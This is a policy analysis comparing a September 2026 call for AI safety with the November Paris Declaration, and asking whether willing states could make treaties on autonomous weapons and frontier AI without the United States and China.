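| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, all Chinese developers |

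Only five of the 20 countries behind the original September Call are on the Paris list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The 15 missing countries include Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Some may not have been at the meeting, and the declaration remained open to new signatures.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but the United States did not sign. Google's decision not to sign is harder to explain, because it had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier and so evidently does not object to voluntary promises in general. Five of the nine companies that signed are smaller developers from Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Britain, whose chiefs had also been invited to the G7 lunch in June.

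Most of the Call's demands have some counterpart in the Paris text:

| The Call, September | The Paris Declaration, November | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Weakened |
| Independent evaluation with enough access | A general promise of independent evaluation, which developers will support "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements | Weakened |
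| Common standards | A common framework for evaluation, with non-sensitive findings in a public repository | Kept, with more detail |
| Shared reporting of serious incidents | A commitment to reporting and early warning, but signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements | Partly kept |
| Scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation for every region | Evaluation methods and results that are easier for all regions to use, through an existing network | Narrowed |
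| Explore an international institution | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help | Mostly dropped |
| Convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds | – | Dropped |
| – | Ways for developers to shut down their models, including during training and internal use | Added |
| – | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Added |
| – | Clearer legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Added |

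The promise to comply with national standards has an effect only where a national authority has set them. The EU has done so, but the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are based, has no federal law on frontier safety.

The shutdown promise is the most important addition because it covers training and internal use as well as released models. But the declaration does not say what would require a company to use the shutdown mechanism. It also omits the Seoul promise to hold back a model that exceeds its developer's own risk thresholds, so on this point it is weaker than the Seoul text, which the declaration's signatories treat as a foundation.

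The companies' presence probably explains some of the softer wording, since the governments could ask for anything in September but needed the companies' agreement in November. Their presence cannot explain all of the softening, because Anthropic was already asking for testing to be required by law. Not every change weakened the text. Canada's copy omits verification from the list of subjects needing immediate results, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include it.

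### Limits, or only testing and disclosure?

Støre has said that frontier development must go at a pace that lets people keep control, but neither document asks any company to slow down. The Call's capability thresholds came closest to a limit on development. Crossing one would have led to a meeting of states, with no agreed consequence, and the thresholds were gone by November. Stubb described three options and chose cooperation. The other two were competing and either withdrawing (in the Finnish version of the quotation) or slowing development (in the Norwegian version).

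So far, these states are promoting testing and disclosure. They can reasonably argue that governments need to see what models can do before they can agree on limits, but Rishi Sunak made much the same argument in 2023, and Britain still has no limit on advanced AI.

Campaigners welcomed the Call and immediately asked for more. On 24 September the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the nonprofit AI Safety Connect urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) objects that companies set, measure and judge their own limits. It proposes that governments use those limits as the starting point for a common threshold that outsiders can verify, and that they open negotiations on it immediately. Starting from existing limits is more practical than asking diplomats to invent a threshold,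 though a limit based on what companies already accept may not restrain them much.

Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, described the Call and the companies' offer of on-site inspectors as "excellent first steps, but we need more" (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*). He wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned them not to shield companies from liability. The Paris text on liability could be read as supporting or opposing such a shield, since its stated aims are to protect people harmed by AI and to give companies "legal certainty".

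After the Paris meeting, CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits. But AI Safety Connect, which had published the September statement with CeSIA, was one of the four civil society groups that endorsed the declaration.

Poorer countries have had less influence. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes governments of the Global South as watching from the sidelines while the White House endorsed the companies' self-regulation. Kenya and South Africa did sign the Call, which promised every region access to expertise as well as oversight. The Paris Declaration offers them less of that, and Sierra Leone's was the only African government on its list by 10 November.

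### After Paris

The clearest follow-up so far is an agreement between two of the signatories. On 12 November Micaelsen and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement covers computing infrastructure first, then military uses of AI, and only then cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes on testing and international governance. It creates no legal obligations, and it shows how readily the same ministers combine concern about AI with plans to build and sell more of it.

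The international institution remains a proposal, but its supporters can pursue it at several meetings in 2027. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, the UN will hold its second global dialogue on AI governance in New York, and Andy Burnham wants an agreement at the G20 in Manchester that November.

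## Could willing states make an AI treaty without the major powers?

The governments behind the Call and the Paris Declaration could turn their promises into a treaty without waiting for the United States or China. Canada led such a treaty on landmines, and Norway led one on cluster munitions. Both countries left the forum where any state could block a decision, negotiated with governments that wanted a ban, and set a deadline. They then relied on the stigma attached to a banned weapon to restrain the states that stayed out.

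Campaigners proposed the same for autonomous weapons as soon as the CCW's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a weak mandate. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark urging states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold also concluded that states serious about the problem would have to seek rules elsewhere.

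Others would rather give the CCW two more years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the outcome a "significant achievement". Negotiators quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) insisted that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function. Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, thinks a process outside the CCW depends on what the 2027–28 talks produce, and on whether the majority has the will to leave if they fail.

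The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules in Geneva, at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and have no more reason to accept them elsewhere. The majority could also lose some support by leaving the CCW. China was open to a protocol there, where it has a veto, but might not join a conference where it has none.

Supporters have enough states to begin. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Canada started the process that led to the landmine treaty with 50 governments, and Norway started the one on cluster munitions with 46. But no government appears to have offered to host negotiations on autonomous weapons, which would mean paying for meetings, producing a draft and annoying some allies.

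### Routes outside the CCW

A government can hold its own treaty conference, as Canada and Norway did. It sets the rules and can admit only states that share the aim, so opponents cannot weaken the text. Those opponents can still dismiss the treaty as one they had no part in making.

The UN General Assembly offers a more official route, also without a veto. In December 2016 it voted to convene negotiations on banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted a treaty the following July. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty.

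The Assembly can also adopt a text that a consensus forum has failed to pass. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed, but in 2019 President Trump renounced the signature.

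This precedent suits autonomous weapons, since 163 states supported the First Committee's resolution in October. But the Arms Trade Treaty was a finished text when it went to the General Assembly, while the CCW's rolling text is only a set of elements. According to Automated Decision Research, 42 countries described it in 2025 as a "work in progress", though sufficient as a basis for negotiations. States could finish it in the CCW by 2028 and take it to the Assembly if a state blocked it there. They would have to avoid weakening it in the meantime to please Russia, or the Assembly would have little of value to adopt.

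### Would the method work for autonomous weapons?

Negotiators could define what they want to forbid, though less easily than they defined a landmine. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who doubts that states can ban AI techniques, because the same technique often has civilian uses. Maas finds that red lines have worked better in the past, although negotiators must still specify the harm they want to prevent. The treaty that campaigners want largely takes this approach, because it would regulate how armies use autonomy.

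Violations would be hard to detect. An expert can identify a mine from its fragments, but a wrecked drone may not show whether a pilot or the software chose the target. Investigators would need the drone's software and records, and its owner would have strong reasons to withhold them.

Armies would also give up more than they did with landmines. Deen quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, crediting drones with most of this year's casualties in Ukraine. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently have been used only in some instances, so a treaty would not cover most drones. But jamming gives both sides a strong reason to automate the rest. The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty because of Russia would probably be hard to recruit.

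A treaty without the major powers could still prevent some deaths, especially if it banned exports. Both sides in Sudan's civil war rely heavily on imported drones, so an export ban would reduce their supply if a supplier country joined, even if neither side did.

Stigma looks like the weakest part of the plan. It helped keep the United States from exporting landmines for three decades, but Chesterman points out that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause. Those governments would struggle to shame Russia for using the same kind of weapons.

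Willing states could therefore make a treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers, and it would probably be worth having if it covered exports. But it would restrain few of the armies developing these weapons fastest.

### Would it work for frontier models?

Research on limiting frontier AI usually assumes that the major powers take part. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a scenario in which China and all NATO members, including the United States, have signed an agreement. Finke calls even this scenario pessimistic, because some weaker developers might remain outside. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out almost all the strong developers.

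Defining a limit is easier for AI than for drones. Aaron Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Finke assumes a similar limit but warns that it would not pause progress, because developers would keep improving their data and methods. If better methods tripled what a given amount of computation could achieve each year, a run of 10^24 operations after two years would match a run of 9 × 10^24 at the start. Members would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady.

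Inspectors could also look for large data centres, which can use a gigawatt of power, about the output of a nuclear reactor, and are visible in satellite images. Those images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the site or the chips. Some researchers propose that members hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt development by withholding its key. Finke expects that, without such a system, damage to a country's reputation would be the main deterrent against cheating.

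The states most willing to sign an AI treaty would give up very little. Norway, for example, has no frontier training runs to stop, whereas Belgium had landmines to destroy when it banned them. The United States and China are unwilling because they would be giving up economic growth and a possible military advantage.

Stigma might affect companies sooner than their governments, because companies can lose staff and customers. But a president who calls the danger from AI a hoax is unlikely to feel much shame about ignoring a treaty on it.

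### If the Call's signatories made a treaty

Suppose the 20 countries listed under the Call by the President of the Republic of Finland agreed to ban AI training above some limit and to use all their economic power against anyone who exceeded it. This example leaves out the EU because the European Commission, which also signed the Call, cannot commit the EU to a treaty without the member governments.

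The table compares the economic output, computing power and leading AI researchers in these countries with those elsewhere. The output figures are rounded from International Monetary Fund estimates. The computing figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which recorded a sample of the world's AI supercomputers. The researcher figures come from the think tank MacroPolo, which estimated where leading AI researchers worked.

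| | In the 20 countries | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (United States); Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (China); Mistral (France) |
| Economic output, 2025 | About $18 trillion, 15% of the world total | United States about $31 trillion, China about $19 trillion |
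| Chip-making equipment | ASML (Netherlands), the only supplier of the most advanced printing machines; Zeiss (Germany), which makes their mirrors | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| AI computing power, 2025 | Some of the remaining 10% | United States 75%, China 15% |
| Leading AI researchers, 2022 | Some of the remaining 30% | United States 42%, China 28% |

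None of the three developers in the member countries is at the frontier, so the treaty would have to work by influencing outsiders.

Members could refuse to buy from a company that broke the limit. Few companies would want to lose access to markets that make up 15% of the world economy, and that share would rise to about a quarter if the whole EU joined. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, though that region includes many non-members. But a sales ban would not directly stop a company from training a model for its own use, and a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. The United States can also cut off access first, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

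Chip-making equipment is the members' greatest source of leverage. To make the leading AI chips, factories need ASML's machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024. If it stopped selling them, the machines already in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would keep running, but they would work less well without ASML's spare parts and engineers.

The Dutch government would take a large risk by withholding ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. They contain American components, so Washington could retaliate against the company, and the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defence. Withholding the machines would put less pressure on China because the Netherlands has never let ASML ship them there. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of their own.

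If willing states barred forbidden training from their data centres, it would mostly move elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates could withhold the most computing capacity, since OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Staff would be even harder to control. A government could forbid its citizens to do such work abroad, but few democracies would try, and many of the citizens who do this work already live in California.

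Britain, France and Japan would strengthen the group considerably. All three signed the Paris Declaration in November. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, Mistral is based in France, and Japan has Tokyo Electron, which makes nearly all the equipment that prepares silicon wafers for ASML's most advanced machines. Even then, the members would be trying to influence decisions that others make. Chesterman argues that states keep great power over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, while a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly and when to release it.

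### One state outside

An army that stops laying landmines prevents future injuries, whatever its neighbours do. But an uncontrollable superintelligence could harm everyone, wherever it was built, so a single developer outside the treaty could defeat a ban.

That argument is a little too strong, since fewer developers also means fewer chances of disaster. Suppose that five developers each have a 20% chance of building such a system within ten years, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

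1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

If two of the five developers stop, the risk falls from 67% to 49%, and if four stop, it falls to 20%. These figures assume that the developers' risks are independent, but in reality a developer whose rivals stop may either relax or hurry to take the lead. None of the five would be in the countries that signed the Call, so the risk would stay at 67% unless the treaty changed what outsiders did.

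If one major power joined without the other, the treaty would mainly delay more advanced AI. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued at their present pace, China would catch up in about seven months.

Supporters of a partial treaty can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with non-members, and eventually every country joined. Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti and colleagues proposed in 2025 that middle powers use trade restrictions in a similar way against countries developing superintelligence, so that staying out would become more costly as more states joined. But the United States, a leading producer of the chemicals, supported the Montreal Protocol from the beginning.

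Willing states could also prepare a text for the major powers to use later. Chesterman argues that big changes in international institutions require a crisis, as when the League of Nations followed the First World War and the UN followed the Second. After something much worse than the Hugging Face break-in, the United States and China might want an agreement, and their diplomats could start from the definitions and inspection rules in that text. This is probably the best reason for small states to begin now, though the text would be more useful if American and Chinese experts had helped to write it.

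The drafters could protect members by making the treaty take effect only after the United States and China had ratified it. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has a similar clause naming 44 states. Thirty years later, it is still not in force because several of those states have not ratified it.

Member states would also have to decide how the limits could end. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This notice period is based on a hypothetical outsider that has enough chips to train a model at the limit but still needs a data centre. The fastest data centre on record took about four months to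 build, so members would have some time to respond before the outsider caught up.

### The chemical weapons route

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for frontier AI than the Mine Ban Treaty. Diplomats negotiated it for more than a decade in the Conference on Disarmament and finished only after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their stocks. So a consensus forum can produce a strict treaty with inspections once the states that matter most want one.

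Frontier AI has some of the conditions that made the Chemical Weapons Convention possible. A few companies do most of the development, in data centres that inspectors could visit. Anthropic and OpenAI already accept outside evaluators, much as the chemical industry came to accept inspectors.

Poison gas was worth almost nothing to chemical companies, which made their money from ordinary products, but AI companies would have to accept limits on their most valuable product. The United States and the Soviet Union also reached their chemical weapons agreement as the Cold War was ending, whereas American leaders now treat competition with China as a reason to reject limits.

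Willing states could start testing inspections without the major powers. In the late 1980s, several years before the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments ran trial inspections at ordinary chemical plants to find out what inspectors could learn without exposing trade secrets. Norway or the United Arab Emirates could run similar trials at a data centre. The results could inform the evaluation framework promised in Paris, but the trials would also have to show whether inspectors can tell what the chips are being used for.
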